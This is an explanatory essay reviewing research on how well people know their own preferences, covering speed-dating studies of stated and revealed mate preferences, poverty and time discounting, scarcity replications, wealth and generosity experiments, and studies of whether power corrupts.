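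Someone who knows her own tastes perfectly can still seem not to. Suppose Anna and Beth meet the same four men. Being funny adds 3 points to how much Anna likes a man but only 1 point to how much Beth likes him, and both women know this about themselves. Their tastes in many other traits also differ. In the table, the first number in each sum is a woman's rating of everything about the man except his humor.

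| Man | Anna's liking | Beth's liking |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (funny) | 3 + 3 = 6 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| Ben (funny) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| Carl (not funny) | 5 | 4 |
| Dan (not funny) | 4 | 3 |

Anna likes the funny men 2 points more than the others on average (6.5 against 4.5), and Beth likes them 3 points more (6.5 against 3.5). A researcher would correctly conclude that humour matters to both women, but wrongly conclude that it matters more to Beth and that Anna had misjudged herself. Beth's gap is larger because the funny men happened to have other qualities she liked. Such coincidences would tend to cancel out if each woman met hundreds of men, but people meet far fewer in an evening of speed dating.

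Zhao and colleagues use simulations to argue that when many traits contribute to attraction, a stated preference for one of them can't predict much. If ten unrelated traits contribute equally, each accounts for only a tenth of the variation in attraction. In their speed-dating study of 1,145 people, they found a link between stated and revealed preferences for four of nine traits.

Zhao and colleagues doubt that combining many traits into one score solves the problem. They tried four ways of doing this on their speed-dating data, and each seemed to show that people liked partners who fitted their ideals. But after shuffling the data to see what scores would arise without any real match, they concluded that the calculations themselves had probably produced this result. Neither a low score nor a high one therefore proves whether people know their own tastes.

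### What evolutionary psychologists reply

Some evolutionary psychologists think speed dating is a poor test of whether men and women want different things in a partner, because the people who attend are too alike. Nearly all students at a good university have decent earning prospects, so a woman who would never marry a man without them has no chance to show it. Similarly, diners choosing between spotless restaurants would seem not to care about hygiene. Arizona State University's *Do men and women really look for different things in a romantic partner?* quotes Oliver Sng, a researcher who makes this argument, as saying that ordinary dating events lack people at the low end.

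*Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices* (Li, Yong and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea by controlling whom people met. According to Zhao and colleagues, each participant in the speed-dating part of the study met two people low on a trait and two who were about average. With this wider range, people who said they cared more about status or looks did respond more to those traits. The samples were small (142 people for status and 93 for looks), but the result suggests that people know what they want to avoid better than what they prefer among acceptable partners.

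Stated preferences may also have most of their effect before a speed date begins. Kurzban and Weeden (2007) studied more than 10,000 customers of HurryDate, a speed-dating company, and found that the preferences they advertised predicted which events they attended. Eastwick and Finkel cite an online dating study in which men with higher incomes received more messages from women, but women's incomes made no such difference. UT Austin's *Review of research calls into question sex differences in face-to-face mate preferences* (2013) reports that looks matter more to men than to women when they judge online profiles, but matter equally to both once they have met.

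A dating profile is a list of features, like the table of rental homes for which renters reported their preferences accurately. People may know fairly well how they judge such a list, but much less about how they will respond to someone in person.

The two sides sometimes disagree about what a study found. *Gender Differences in Mate Selection* (Fisman, Iyengar and colleagues, 2006) reports a speed-dating experiment with graduate students in which men responded more to looks, women gave more weight to intelligence, and women preferred men from affluent neighbourhoods. Schmitt and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that status affects women's choices but not men's. Eastwick and Finkel read it as showing that the sexes did not differ in their response to ambition or a wealthy home town. Both readings are possible, because an effect can be detectable in women and not in men even when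 the difference between the sexes is too small to be sure of.

Schmitt and colleagues add that people may have only superficial cues, such as looks, at a first meeting. Stated ideals might therefore matter more later, when couples know each other well. Eastwick (2011) describes early evidence for this: people whose partners matched their ideals were happier together and less likely to separate, while at speed dates the match made no difference. But the 43-country study found almost the same corrected match for people in relationships (0.17) as for single people (0.19). Eastwick and colleagues now suspect that the earlier contrast came from differences in scoring. Researchers studying couples had usually compared whole profiles without correcting for what everyone wants, while those studying speed dates had usually tested one trait at a time.

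### When partners are scarce

What people look for may also depend on who is available. Fisman and colleagues found that women were much more selective at larger events, while men were equally selective at events of any size. A woman who will meet twenty men in an evening can be more selective than one who will meet ten. Women at larger events may therefore have the same tastes and simply more options.

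One of the better-tested claims about whole communities is that the adult sex ratio, the number of men for each woman, affects the kinds of relationships people pursue. In theory, members of the scarcer sex can insist on the kind they want, and the other sex has to offer it. Ryan Schacht and Monique Borgerhoff Mulder (2015), in *Sex ratio effects on reproductive strategies in humans*, compared eight Makushi communities in southern Guyana, where migration had left some with more men than women and others with fewer. Men were more inclined than women towards short-term, low-commitment relationships where men were in the minority, but the sexes did not differ where men outnumbered women.

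The communities all belonged to one ethnic group, so cultural differences are an unlikely explanation. But the men who stayed at home may have differed from those who left, and the study did not follow individuals as the sex ratio changed. It also does not show whether the motive itself depends on the ratio. A man with many rivals may want casual affairs as much as ever but know he has little chance of one, or the lack of opportunity may gradually make him want something else.

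Other claims of this kind have less support. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Across 45 Countries* (2020), Kathryn Walter and colleagues surveyed 14,399 people and confirmed the usual differences in what men and women say they want. Couples were closer in age in countries with more gender equality, but neither equality nor the prevalence of disease reliably predicted people's other preferences.

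The most disputed claim is that women's taste in men changes over the menstrual cycle. Some evolutionary psychologists proposed that on fertile days women are more attracted to masculine men, whose looks supposedly indicate good genes, and many small studies seemed to support this. In 2014, two teams reviewed the evidence and came to opposite conclusions. Benedict Jones and colleagues (2018) then tested 584 women repeatedly and found no compelling evidence that their preference for masculine faces changed with their hormone levels.

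Sexual desire itself may still vary with the menstrual cycle. Ruben Arslan and colleagues (2021) collected more than 26,000 diary entries from about a thousand women, comparing those with natural cycles to those taking hormonal contraceptives, who don't ovulate. Women with natural cycles reported more desire on their fertile days, both for their partners and for other men. The increase did not depend on how attractive their partners were, although the theory had predicted that it would be women with less attractive partners who became more interested in other men.

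## Poverty, danger and wealth

On average, poorer people save less, borrow more, have children earlier and find it harder to give up smoking than richer people. Pepper and Nettle (2017), in *The behavioural constellation of deprivation*, point out that each of these behaviours involves a trade-off between the present and the future. A tight budget explains some of them, since someone who spends her whole wage on rent and food can't save even if she wants to. But smoking costs more than not smoking, so a lack of money can't fully explain why poorer people smoke more.

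Poverty might change what people want as well as what they can afford. Or it might change what they expect but not what they want. A woman who wants a comfortable old age as much as anybody else may still give up little for it if she doubts she will live to enjoy it.

### When waiting doesn't pay

A reward is worth less if the person waiting for it may never collect it. If *s* is the chance each year that she will still be able to collect, a reward *R* due in *t* years is worth on average

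*R* × *s*ᵗ

Suppose two women can each have £100 today or £150 in two years. The first lives somewhere safe, and her yearly chance of survival, *s*, is 0.95. The later payment is worth £150 × 0.95² ≈ £135 to her, so she should wait. The second lives somewhere dangerous, where *s* is 0.75. The later payment is worth only about £84 to her, so she should take the £100. The women care equally about money and about the future, and the second looks impatient only because she is less likely to survive to collect the later payment.

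Pepper and Nettle apply this reasoning to health. The benefits of giving up cigarettes come decades later, provided that nothing else kills the smoker first. Pepper and Nettle call the risk of death that people can't reduce by their own behaviour extrinsic mortality risk. In the United Kingdom in the late 1990s, people in the poorest tenth of neighbourhoods were more than 5.7 times as likely to be murdered as people in the richest tenth. In a mathematical model that Nettle published in 2010, an extrinsic risk of 1 per cent raises the total risk of death to 1.39 per cent, and an extrinsic risk of 5 per cent raises it to 6.15 per cent, because looking after one's health becomes less worthwhile.

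However, death is far too rare to explain how impatient people are about money. Riis-Vestergaard and Haushofer (2017) compared death rates with a survey of 53 countries, in which people valued a payment due in a year at 46 per cent of the same payment today. People did discount the future more in countries with higher mortality. But the average risk of dying within the year was 0.148 per cent, which by itself would make $100 next year worth about $99.85 now. Riis-Vestergaard and Haushofer calculate that mortality accounts for 0.13 per cent of the discounting.

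They think Pepper and Nettle are right about control but wrong to emphasise death, because people can fail to collect a reward for much more ordinary reasons. In their own surveys in Kenya, they typically can't find 10 to 15 per cent of respondents a year later. When Kenyans could earn half a day's wage by sending a text message on a set date, about half of them forgot if the date was a month away. Someone who was owed $100, and saw a 15 per cent chance of losing touch with the debtor and a 50 per cent chance of forgetting to claim the money, would value it at 0.85 × 0.5 × 100 = $42.50. The two risks come from different tasks, so it is a coincidence that the answer is close to the survey's 46 per cent, but they are large enough to matter.

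Broken promises can have the same effect. Pepper and Nettle cite an experiment in which children were less willing to wait for a larger reward if the experimenter had already let them down.

### Whether danger changes the drive

The behaviour described so far could come from people working out the odds and acting on them, with the same wants as before. The evolutionary account adds that danger may change the wants themselves. If early death was common in some places and times and rare in others, selection could have favoured mechanisms that detect danger and respond by making immediate rewards more attractive, or by making people want children sooner. The psychologist Bruce Ellis and his colleagues distinguish harsh surroundings, where rates of death and illness are high, from unpredictable ones, where those rates vary a great deal. They argue that either can favour having children early.

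Biologists have good evidence for a similar process across generations. Mammals with high natural mortality mature earlier and have larger litters. When researchers raised the death rate of adult fruit flies in the laboratory, the flies evolved shorter lives and an earlier peak in fertility. Pepper and Nettle apply this reasoning to changes within one human lifetime. They note that the age at which women first give birth changes with local death rates too quickly for genetic change to be the cause.

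Several findings fit their account. Earthquake survivors and recently bereaved people discount future rewards more steeply than others do. But these findings don't show that a drive has changed, because people can also draw conclusions about the future from a disaster or a death. Some people do so explicitly. Low-income American teenage mothers told the researcher Arline Geronimus that women should have children early, while they are still healthy enough to cope. A young offender in Atlanta explained why he didn't plan ahead: "Might not be a tomorrow. Might get shot. Might get hit by a bus."

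Impatience could also cause poverty, since people who don't save or study tend to earn less. Pepper and Nettle mention a twin study suggesting that genes may also affect how willing people are to wait. They still think surroundings matter more for most people, but comparing rich and poor people can't settle the question.

### Fast and slow lives

Many psychologists place this account within life-history theory, which biologists developed to explain how organisms divide limited energy between growth, survival and reproduction. Mice mature and breed much earlier than elephants, and some psychologists place individual people on a similar scale from fast to slow. A person at the fast end supposedly matures and has children early, takes risks and dislikes waiting.

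Nettle himself thinks psychology has borrowed life-history theory loosely. Nettle and Frankenhuis (2019), in *The evolution of life-history theory*, analysed which works researchers cite together and found that the literature shared a core of references until about 2010 and then fragmented. According to *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology*, all 20 recent psychology papers in a sample mentioned a continuum from fast to slow, but only two of 20 papers on other species did. Psychologists had also added traits such as optimism and religiosity, which don't appear in the biological models.

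Brendan Zietsch and Morgan Sidari have criticised the inference from differences between species to differences between individuals. Even if species that breed early also tend to live shorter lives, as mice do compared with elephants, it doesn't follow that people who have children early tend to die younger.

Psychologists often measure a person's position on the continuum with a questionnaire. Gruijters and Fleuren (2017), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, object that this confuses what traits do with how they work. Wings and hollow bones both help a bird to fly, but a bird has no inner quantity of "flight" that produces them. Patience and late parenthood might likewise serve the same function without having a common cause. People confuse ultimate and proximate explanations in the same way when they claim that a pregnant woman "really" avoids coffee to protect her embryo.

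Pepper and Nettle's narrower claim has also met objections. *The elusive constellations of poverty* (2017) argues that poor people's behaviour varies too much for one cluster to describe it. Another commentary, whose title begins *The behavioural constellation of deprivation* (2017), points out that some poor parents are eager to educate their children, and that richer people sometimes use more drugs or alcohol. Pepper and Nettle's reply, *Strengths, altered investment, risk management, and other elaborations on the behavioural constellation* (2017), explains that they never meant to include every behaviour that varies with wealth, or to claim that the behaviours are adaptive. They regard the behaviours only as understandable responses to circumstances. That position is easier to defend, but it could also be true if poor people had exactly the same motives as everyone else.

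### Making people feel poor

Another theory attributes the effects of poverty to a state of mind that anyone can enter. In their book *Scarcity*, the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that having too little of something captures a person's attention and leaves less for everything else. *Replicating scarcity* (Collins, 2022) describes their best-known experiment, conducted in a New Jersey shopping mall. Shoppers thought about how they would pay for an imagined car repair, then solved reasoning puzzles. Poorer shoppers did worse after thinking about a $3,000 repair than after a $300 one, while richer shoppers did equally well after either.

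If the theory is right, scarcity should change how people think only while it lasts. *Individual differences in decision-making* contrasts this with the possibility that scarcity early in life makes people permanently prefer immediate rewards, even if they later become comfortable.

Researchers can create a feeling of scarcity simply by asking people to remember or imagine being short of something, and they have reported effects on outcomes ranging from pain to product preferences. In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) tested how reliable such findings are. They started with 198 articles that cited an influential scarcity paper, identified those with experiments they could repeat online, and chose 20 studies. They used 2.5 times as many participants as the original studies and published their plans in advance.

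Only four of the 20 replications produced a statistically significant effect. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 80 per cent of the replications, and went in the opposite direction in 30 per cent. A year later, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original ones, leaving four successes out of 19 (*Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review and an assessment*, 2022). They also acknowledged that two of the original studies had found no effect. Mullainathan, Shafir and two co-authors, who had pointed out some of the errors, replied in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023).

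In three of the four successful replications, participants thought about being short of money and then made a decision about money or shopping. In one, an imagined loss of income made people care less about distant rewards. The replications gave little support to the broader claims about thinking ability and well-being. But spending a few minutes of an online study remembering being broke is different from living in poverty, and O'Donnell and colleagues did not repeat the field studies of people who are poor.

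A shortage of money can also change behaviour without creating a special state of mind. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* (2026) discusses an eye-tracking experiment in which participants ordered from a restaurant menu. Those with a small budget spent more time looking at the prices because they had to add up the cost of their order, which people with plenty to spend could ignore. A rich diner would also spend more time looking at the prices if she had left most of her money at home.

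### Before and after payday

Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, used the pay cycle to distinguish a shortage of cash from a change in preferences. They randomly assigned low-income American households to complete an online survey shortly before or after payday. The groups were alike on average, except that those surveyed before payday had less money.

People surveyed before payday were more present-biased about money, meaning they gave extra weight to receiving it immediately. This needn't mean they had become less patient. Suppose a woman has an electricity bill due on Thursday, with a £20 charge for paying late, and her wages arrive on Friday. If she is offered £50 today or £60 next week, taking the £50 lets her pay the bill on time and avoid the charge, which leaves her £10 better off than if she had waited. She would make the same choice even if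 she cared as much about next week as about today.

Carvalho and colleagues also had participants choose between doing tedious work sooner or later, to check whether patience itself had changed. Someone who had become less patient would want to postpone the work, while someone who was only short of money would have no reason to. People surveyed before payday were no more inclined to postpone it than those surveyed afterwards. The two groups also took similar risks and did equally well on tests of thinking ability, which is hard to reconcile with Mullainathan and Shafir's theory.

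The study is good evidence that being short of money for a few days changes what people need more than it changes what they want. It is much weaker evidence about lasting poverty, because everyone in it had a low income, including the people who had just been paid, and all of them knew that more money was coming.

A sudden loss may affect people differently from a predictable shortage. Farmers in Ethiopia who had lost income to drought discounted the future more steeply, but *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates* notes that they may simply have needed food that day. It adds that the cause could be either being poor or having become poorer, since a drought does both. The experiment it reports was therefore run in a laboratory, where participants who lost income became more impatient. These participants could still buy food, so their impatience is harder to attribute to urgent need.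 *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a review, likewise concludes that feeling financially deprived tends to make people more impatient, although going without sleep or nicotine makes little difference.

The effects of gaining money are easier to study fairly, because chance can decide who receives it. David Cesarini and colleagues (2017) followed Swedish lottery players and found that winners' annual earnings fell by roughly 1 per cent of the prize. In a recent American trial, a thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about an hour less each week than a comparison group who received $50 a month, and they gave more money to other people. These results are not evidence that money gives people new desires, because a man who had always wanted more time with his children, or to help his sister with her rent, would behave in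 the same way once he could afford to.

### Wealth and generosity

Paul Piff and colleagues reported in 2012 that richer people behave less ethically. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic status* summarises their seven studies, in which people of higher social class were more likely to break the law while driving, take valued goods, lie in a negotiation and cheat to improve their chances of winning. In the last study, when participants first thought about the benefits of greed, poorer people became as willing to behave badly as richer ones.

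*A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* sets out the explanation given for why poor people would be more compassionate. Because they can't pay for help with their problems, they have to rely on other people. This was said to make them more attentive to others, and so more compassionate, whereas rich people don't need to notice others.

But a rich driver can pay a traffic fine more easily than a poor one, so differences in how they drive may only reflect how easily they can pay. Experiments on giving have the opposite problem, because €10 is a smaller sacrifice for a millionaire. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior in a field experiment*, looked for a kind act that would be about the same sacrifice for everyone.

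Researchers chose 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million and €27,000 respectively. Dressed as postal workers, they put a letter addressed to somebody else through each door. The envelope was transparent enough to show a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson Joost, along with a gift of €5 or €20. Half the envelopes contained a banknote. The rest contained a bank-transfer card that only Joost could use, so residents had nothing to gain by keeping it. They could return the letter by dropping it into a postbox, and they did not know they were in an experiment.

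| Contents of the envelope | Rich households that returned it | Poor households that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 76.7% | 27.8% |
| Bank-transfer card | 85.6% | 47.8% |

Temptation affected poor households, who were 20 percentage points less likely to return cash than a card. They also became about 8 points less likely to return a letter with each week after payday, while rich households returned letters at the same rate all month. For a card, Andreoni and colleagues' estimates imply a gap between rich and poor of about 31 points just after payday and 55 points three weeks later. Nearly half of the later gap therefore varies with the pay cycle. In the American payday study, running short affected only choices about money. But returning a card brought the household no money, so a shortage may affect more than decisions about cash.

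Andreoni and colleagues ruled out several mundane explanations for the remaining 31 points. The post office was not losing letters in poor districts, since 84 of 85 test letters arrived. In a survey, 89 per cent of social-housing tenants knew that they could return a letter through a public postbox. When the researchers offered €20 for posting a letter, 60 per cent of poor households and 69 per cent of rich ones did so, a difference that could be due to chance. Making Joost sound poor hardly changed how many poor households returned his card.

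Rich households may have cared more about Joost. They were also likely to be better educated, and a person who worries about rent all month may not give much thought to a stranger's post, even on payday. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show that money would make a particular person kinder, because it compared households that were already rich or poor. Returning a letter is a small kindness, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that wealth makes people selfish.

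Later research also contradicts Piff and colleagues' conclusion. *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* (2025) found no sign that people of higher social class were more willing to deceive someone in an imaginary negotiation, and in most samples they were less willing. It also found little difference in compassion between the classes. *Human altruistic tendencies vary with both the costliness of selfless acts* reports that people in poorer neighbourhoods returned fewer lost letters, although nobody can be sure who picks up a lost letter. People were also about half as likely to return a letter if they probably had to buy a stamp first, so even a small cost discourages many people who would otherwise help.

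### What people expect of themselves and others

Many people would have predicted the opposite of the Dutch experiment's result. Andreoni and colleagues note that the stereotype of the selfish rich is common around the world. Few people have been both rich and poor, so most have to guess how wealth would affect their own behaviour, and they may base that guess on the same stereotype.

People can be perceptive about the circumstances they live in. The Kenyans who had to send a text message preferred an earlier date because they knew they were likely to forget a later one. An observer might have mistaken this for impatience. Such practical self-knowledge ought to help people plan.

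People's beliefs about danger are less reliable. In a survey of North American adults, Pepper and Nettle found that poorer people attributed more of their own risk of death to causes beyond their control, and that this belief best predicted how much effort respondents said they put into their health. The belief has some basis, since poorer people do face more such risks. But according to the commentary on the "messy reality" of poverty, people's ideas about local death rates can be badly distorted, so a response that makes sense given someone's beliefs may be aimed at a danger that is actually very small.

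People may also respond to danger without realising it. In another of Pepper and Nettle's experiments, participants who had read that common causes of death were controllable were more likely to choose a healthy snack. Yet those who took the healthy snack did not report a stronger intention to eat healthily than those who took the other one. If asked why they chose the fruit, they might well have said that they just fancied it.

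## Gaining power

Most people who gain power have had little of it before, so they have to guess how they will behave with it. The historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an evolutionary explanation of why it might, and of why the people it corrupts wouldn't expect it to.

### A reformer with no hidden plan

Yudkowsky argues that selection favoured people who enjoyed power and exploited it, because a man who used power to take several wives and give his own children more of the meat would have left more descendants than one who didn't. But nobody would support a would-be chief who announced this plan. He could lie, but people are imperfect liars, so selection could also have favoured young men who honestly believed that the current rulers were corrupt and that the good of the tribe required their overthrow.

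Suppose such a man succeeds and finds that he likes being in charge. He feels that he deserves some reward for his efforts, and that his children deserve more help than other people's. He may still think he is serving the tribe, and he never planned to betray his followers. He had a drive that made power rewarding, but he hadn't felt it before because he had never held power.

Yudkowsky's reformer is right about what he wants now but wrong about what he will want later, like the biologist who stocks up on coffee in the first week of her pregnancy. He has no hidden knowledge of the truth, whereas in von Hippel and Trivers's theory of self-deception, an unconscious part of the mind may still hold it.

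In a follow-up essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky argues more generally that people sometimes do something because they think it will help others, but doing it triggers other adaptations that benefit themselves. He concludes that someone who feels it would be right to cheat their way into power should distrust the feeling and follow a rule against cheating, even when breaking the rule seems best for everyone. He believes this weakness is a specific biological adaptation, which a well-designed AI would not develop by itself.

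He also thinks people can resist it. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he wrote his own account of the experience, and realised that he could tell only his side and make the reporter look bad. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure, which he recognised as the temptation of unchecked power. It faded after a few minutes. The theory may have influenced how he interpreted the feeling, so the story is weak evidence for the theory.

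Readers of his original essay suggested simpler explanations, which don't require a drive that evolved for exploiting power. A ruler may have the same small faults as before but face larger temptations and have nobody left to contradict him. Or morality may be partly a way for people of roughly equal strength to settle their conflicts, so that a much stronger person has less need of it.

### Societies that kept their leaders down

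Yudkowsky admitted that readers might call his account a just-so story. He thought the most important objection was that hunter-gatherer bands don't have the powerful chiefs his account depends on, because their members stop anyone from rising too far above the rest.

In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) surveyed societies of this kind. He noticed that egalitarian behaviour occurs in very different conditions and concluded that people create it on purpose, whereas other researchers had explained it mainly by ecological or social conditions. People disapprove of bossy leaders and act together to control them, so that the followers dominate the leader. An *American Scientist* review of his later book lists ridicule, criticism, ostracism and even execution among their methods. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* adds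 disobedience and desertion.

If human ancestors lived like this, a man who tried to take extra wives and meat risked being killed. Selection would then have favoured exploiting power much less strongly than Yudkowsky's story assumes, or only on a small scale, such as a respected hunter keeping a slightly larger share.

However, people would hardly need to ridicule and execute would-be chiefs if nobody wanted to be chief. A Southern Illinois University Edwardsville summary of Boehm's argument gives the guiding principle as "Dominate if possible, but by all means avoid being dominated." On this view, people in egalitarian bands still wanted power, but their fear of one another's power kept that desire in check.

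Boehm's work suggests another explanation for the reformer's sincerity. In a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, he traces egalitarian behaviour to a dislike of being dominated. A man who hates taking orders will sincerely oppose a bossy chief. If he also enjoys giving orders, he may become bossy himself after replacing the chief. He would behave as in Yudkowsky's story, but his sincerity needn't have evolved as a way of winning followers.

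### Whether power corrupts people or reveals them

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asks why people say that power corrupts when it might be at least as true that power reveals. His examples are Mao Zedong, whom people considered a sincere idealist in his youth, and the early Chinese Communist Party, which seemed to want to learn about democracy from the West. Their later abuses led Dai to suggest that altruism is a mask that evolution made people wear in some circumstances, and that they drop it once they are powerful enough not to need it.

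The young Mao's mask may have been a knowing pretence of caring about other people, in which case power revealed a motive he already had. Or he may have cared and stopped once he was secure, in which case his motive changed, even though the drive behind the new motive had been there all along. In the second case, Dai and Yudkowsky would be describing the same man in different words. Dai and Yudkowsky disagree about the facts only if people know, or could find out by looking inward, that they are wearing a mask.

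One critic objected that altruism has little to do with gaining power. Julius Caesar, for example, rose by organising violence, and compassion seems to have become an important ideal too recently for evolution to explain it. Dai replied that genes may give people a range of moral values, and that culture determines which ones they stress. People would then have evolved to follow the local morality while it helped them gain power, whether that meant kindness or courage in battle. If so, ambitious people in different cultures should profess different ideals but abandon them in similar circumstances.

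Another objection is that some of the worst tyrants did not live self-indulgently. Hitler and Stalin seem to have used their power mostly to gain more of it and to hurt supposed enemies, which is not what we would expect if men evolved to turn power into wives and food. A defender of the theory can reply that no ancestor ruled more than a few thousand people, so human drives are not adapted to power on a modern scale. But if the theory is compatible with both luxury and austerity, neither is evidence for it. Such men's ideals may also have been cruel from the beginning. A young Stalin might already have thought that achieving communism justified sending opponents to labour camps, in which case power changed only his ability to do it.

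Dai calls people evil if they are willing to inflict great harm on others for their own ends. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, reserves the word for people who want to hurt others for its own sake, and thinks very few do. He thinks most of the harm people do is a by-product of getting something they want, such as meat, or comes from not caring enough to help. Dai answered that someone who kills thousands to stay in power is worse than selfish. Barnett's distinction still matters for understanding motives, because a ruler can do far more harm than a shopkeeper while wanting the same things.

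### How to tell the explanations apart

Suppose a town's mayors take more bribes than its other residents. Perhaps being mayor changed what they wanted. Perhaps they had always been willing to take bribes, but nobody offered them any until they took office. Or perhaps dishonest people are more likely to run for mayor and win.

If the town chose its mayors by lottery, ambition would not affect who took office. Any remaining difference between mayors and other residents would mean that the office had either changed people or given them an opportunity. To separate these explanations, someone would have to offer other residents the same bribe at the same risk of being caught. If they accepted it as readily as the mayors, the office had only given mayors the opportunity to do what people were already willing to do. If they refused and the lottery mayors accepted, the office had probably changed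 what people wanted.

When a reader asked Yudkowsky to choose among several explanations, he endorsed both the idea that power corrupts people and the idea that corrupt people are more likely to gain power.

### Leaders chosen at random

In the first experiment of *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 people from business classes at a Swiss university and made 162 of them leaders at random. Each leader decided how to split money with either one or three anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say. Some leaders could choose among three ways of dividing the money, and others had a fourth option that paid them much more.

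An "antisocial" choice gave the leader more money but cost the followers more than the leader gained. Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39 per cent chance of making such a choice. The chance was 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with a fourth option, and 78 per cent with both. Since power was assigned at random, the leaders' ambition can't explain the difference.

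The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone became a leader, Bendahan and colleagues asked participants which option a responsible leader should choose, and told everyone the result. Only 3.33 per cent named the antisocial option. The researchers then appointed 168 leaders, who each made 15 decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 leaders received two more followers, and in the third they also received a very antisocial option. The amounts, in points worth two cents each, were as follows.

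| Option | Leader receives | A single follower receives | Each of three followers receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Prosocial | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Antisocial | 150 | 10 | 50 |
| Very antisocial (third stage only) | 250 | – | 10 |

Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 47 per cent of those who stayed at low power never chose it in the last two stages, compared with only 19 per cent of those who gained power. The group that gained power had already been slightly more antisocial in the first stage, when everyone had the same power, but its behaviour also got worse over time, while the other group's did not.

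Leaders who scored higher on a questionnaire about honesty made fewer antisocial choices at first, but power had about the same effect on them as on everyone else. The effect of power was strongest in people with high testosterone.

Bendahan and colleagues believe that power changes people by making it less painful to break a social norm. Their model can be written in a simple form. If a leader gains *x* points by going beyond what the norm allows, his satisfaction is

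*x* − λ*x*

where λ measures how bad he feels about each extra point. Suppose λ is 1.2. Taking 50 extra points then leaves him worse off by 10, so he obeys the norm, and taking 150 would leave him worse off by 30. If power reduces λ to 0.8, he gains 10 from the first choice and 30 from the second, so he starts to take the money. His motives have changed.

But the same behaviour could occur without any such change. Breaking the norm may feel about equally bad however much a leader gains from it. If it always feels as bad as losing 60 points, he will turn down an extra 50 and accept an extra 150. The table also shows that an antisocial leader takes 60 points from a single follower, but only 20 from each of three. A leader who cares about how much any one person loses could refuse the first option and accept the second without feeling guilty. In the second experiment, antisocial choices increased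 most clearly when the more profitable option became available. Bendahan and colleagues define power partly as having more options, so their experiments can't fully separate the effect of power on motives from the effect of better offers.

The results also count against a simple version of Dai's theory. If people behave well only because others might punish them, leaders with little power should have behaved as badly as the rest, since they were equally anonymous and their followers equally helpless, but they behaved better. Still, just over half of the low-power leaders who had rejected the antisocial option later chose it at least once, so a good deal of selfishness appeared without any increase in power.

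### Candidates who barely won

Leaders in laboratory experiments hold power for less than an hour and play for modest sums. Real politicians hold it for years, but they chose to seek it, so they may have been unusual before they won. Comparing candidates in close elections reduces this problem. Narrow winners are probably much like narrow losers, so later differences between them likely result from holding office.

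In *The Private Returns to Public Office*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2014) used this method to study politicians in Indian states, where all candidates must disclose their assets. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5 per cent a year faster than runners-up's, and the difference also appeared in close elections. Suppose two candidates each own 10 million rupees, and the loser's wealth grows by 10 per cent a year and the winner's by 14. After five years, the loser has about 16.1 million and the winner about 19.3 million.

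The advantage was greater in more corrupt states and for ministers, so Fisman and colleagues suspect that politicians were using their positions to enrich themselves. In *Politicians' Payments in a Proportional Party System*, Berg (2020) found that members of the Swedish parliament also gained financially, but mostly because their official pay was relatively high.

*Private Returns to Bureaucratic Appointments* (Chaudhary and Yuan, 2021) followed elite Indian bureaucrats, who are unelected and earn fixed salaries. After a transfer to an important ministry, the value of their assets grew 10 per cent a year faster. Lasting differences in character can't easily explain the change, because the study followed the same people over time, but bureaucrats who obtained such transfers may have been getting richer for other reasons.

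But wealth is a poor measure of motives. The economist Bastos mentions a Brazilian mayor convicted of illicit enrichment for putting up a public building on land that he owned and leased to the municipality. The candidate he defeated might have liked to do the same but had no power to commission a public building. Close elections can show that the winners weren't simply greedier people to begin with, but not whether office made them greedier or gave them a chance the losers lacked.

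Enemark et al. (2016) avoided this difficulty by giving election winners and losers in Zambia the same opportunities. They recruited politicians who had narrowly won or lost and had them play games that measured reciprocity, the tendency to return favours. Holding office made politicians more reciprocal, which is better evidence that power changes people than a difference in wealth would be. But returning favours is not the same as being selfish, since it helps politicians to strike honest bargains as well as to repay bribes. They may also have learned it as a habit of the job.

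### Who seeks power and who keeps it

Politicians as a group can become more or less honest without any of them changing. Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019) found in *Financial disclosure and political selection* that after Indian states introduced financial disclosure, the share of incumbents who left politics rose by 13 percentage points. Those who stayed were more likely to win, perhaps because voters assumed that politicians with something to hide had left.

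How people get power also predicts how they use it. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* reports an experiment in which some participants gained power by reporting false numbers. They gave other people less money than honest power-holders did, as one would expect if ruthless people tend to rise. But they made larger offers when the recipients could veto the division. This fits Dai's image of a mask, since they were generous only when they needed someone's agreement.

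Followers sometimes prefer selfish leaders. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, players elected representatives who decided how much to contribute to a common goal. After the first game, the representatives whom voters kept had contributed less than those they removed. Selfish voters mostly chose selfish candidates, and fair voters chose fair ones. Yudkowsky's reformer has to seem devoted to everyone's good, but a group competing with others may want a leader who bargains hard for it.

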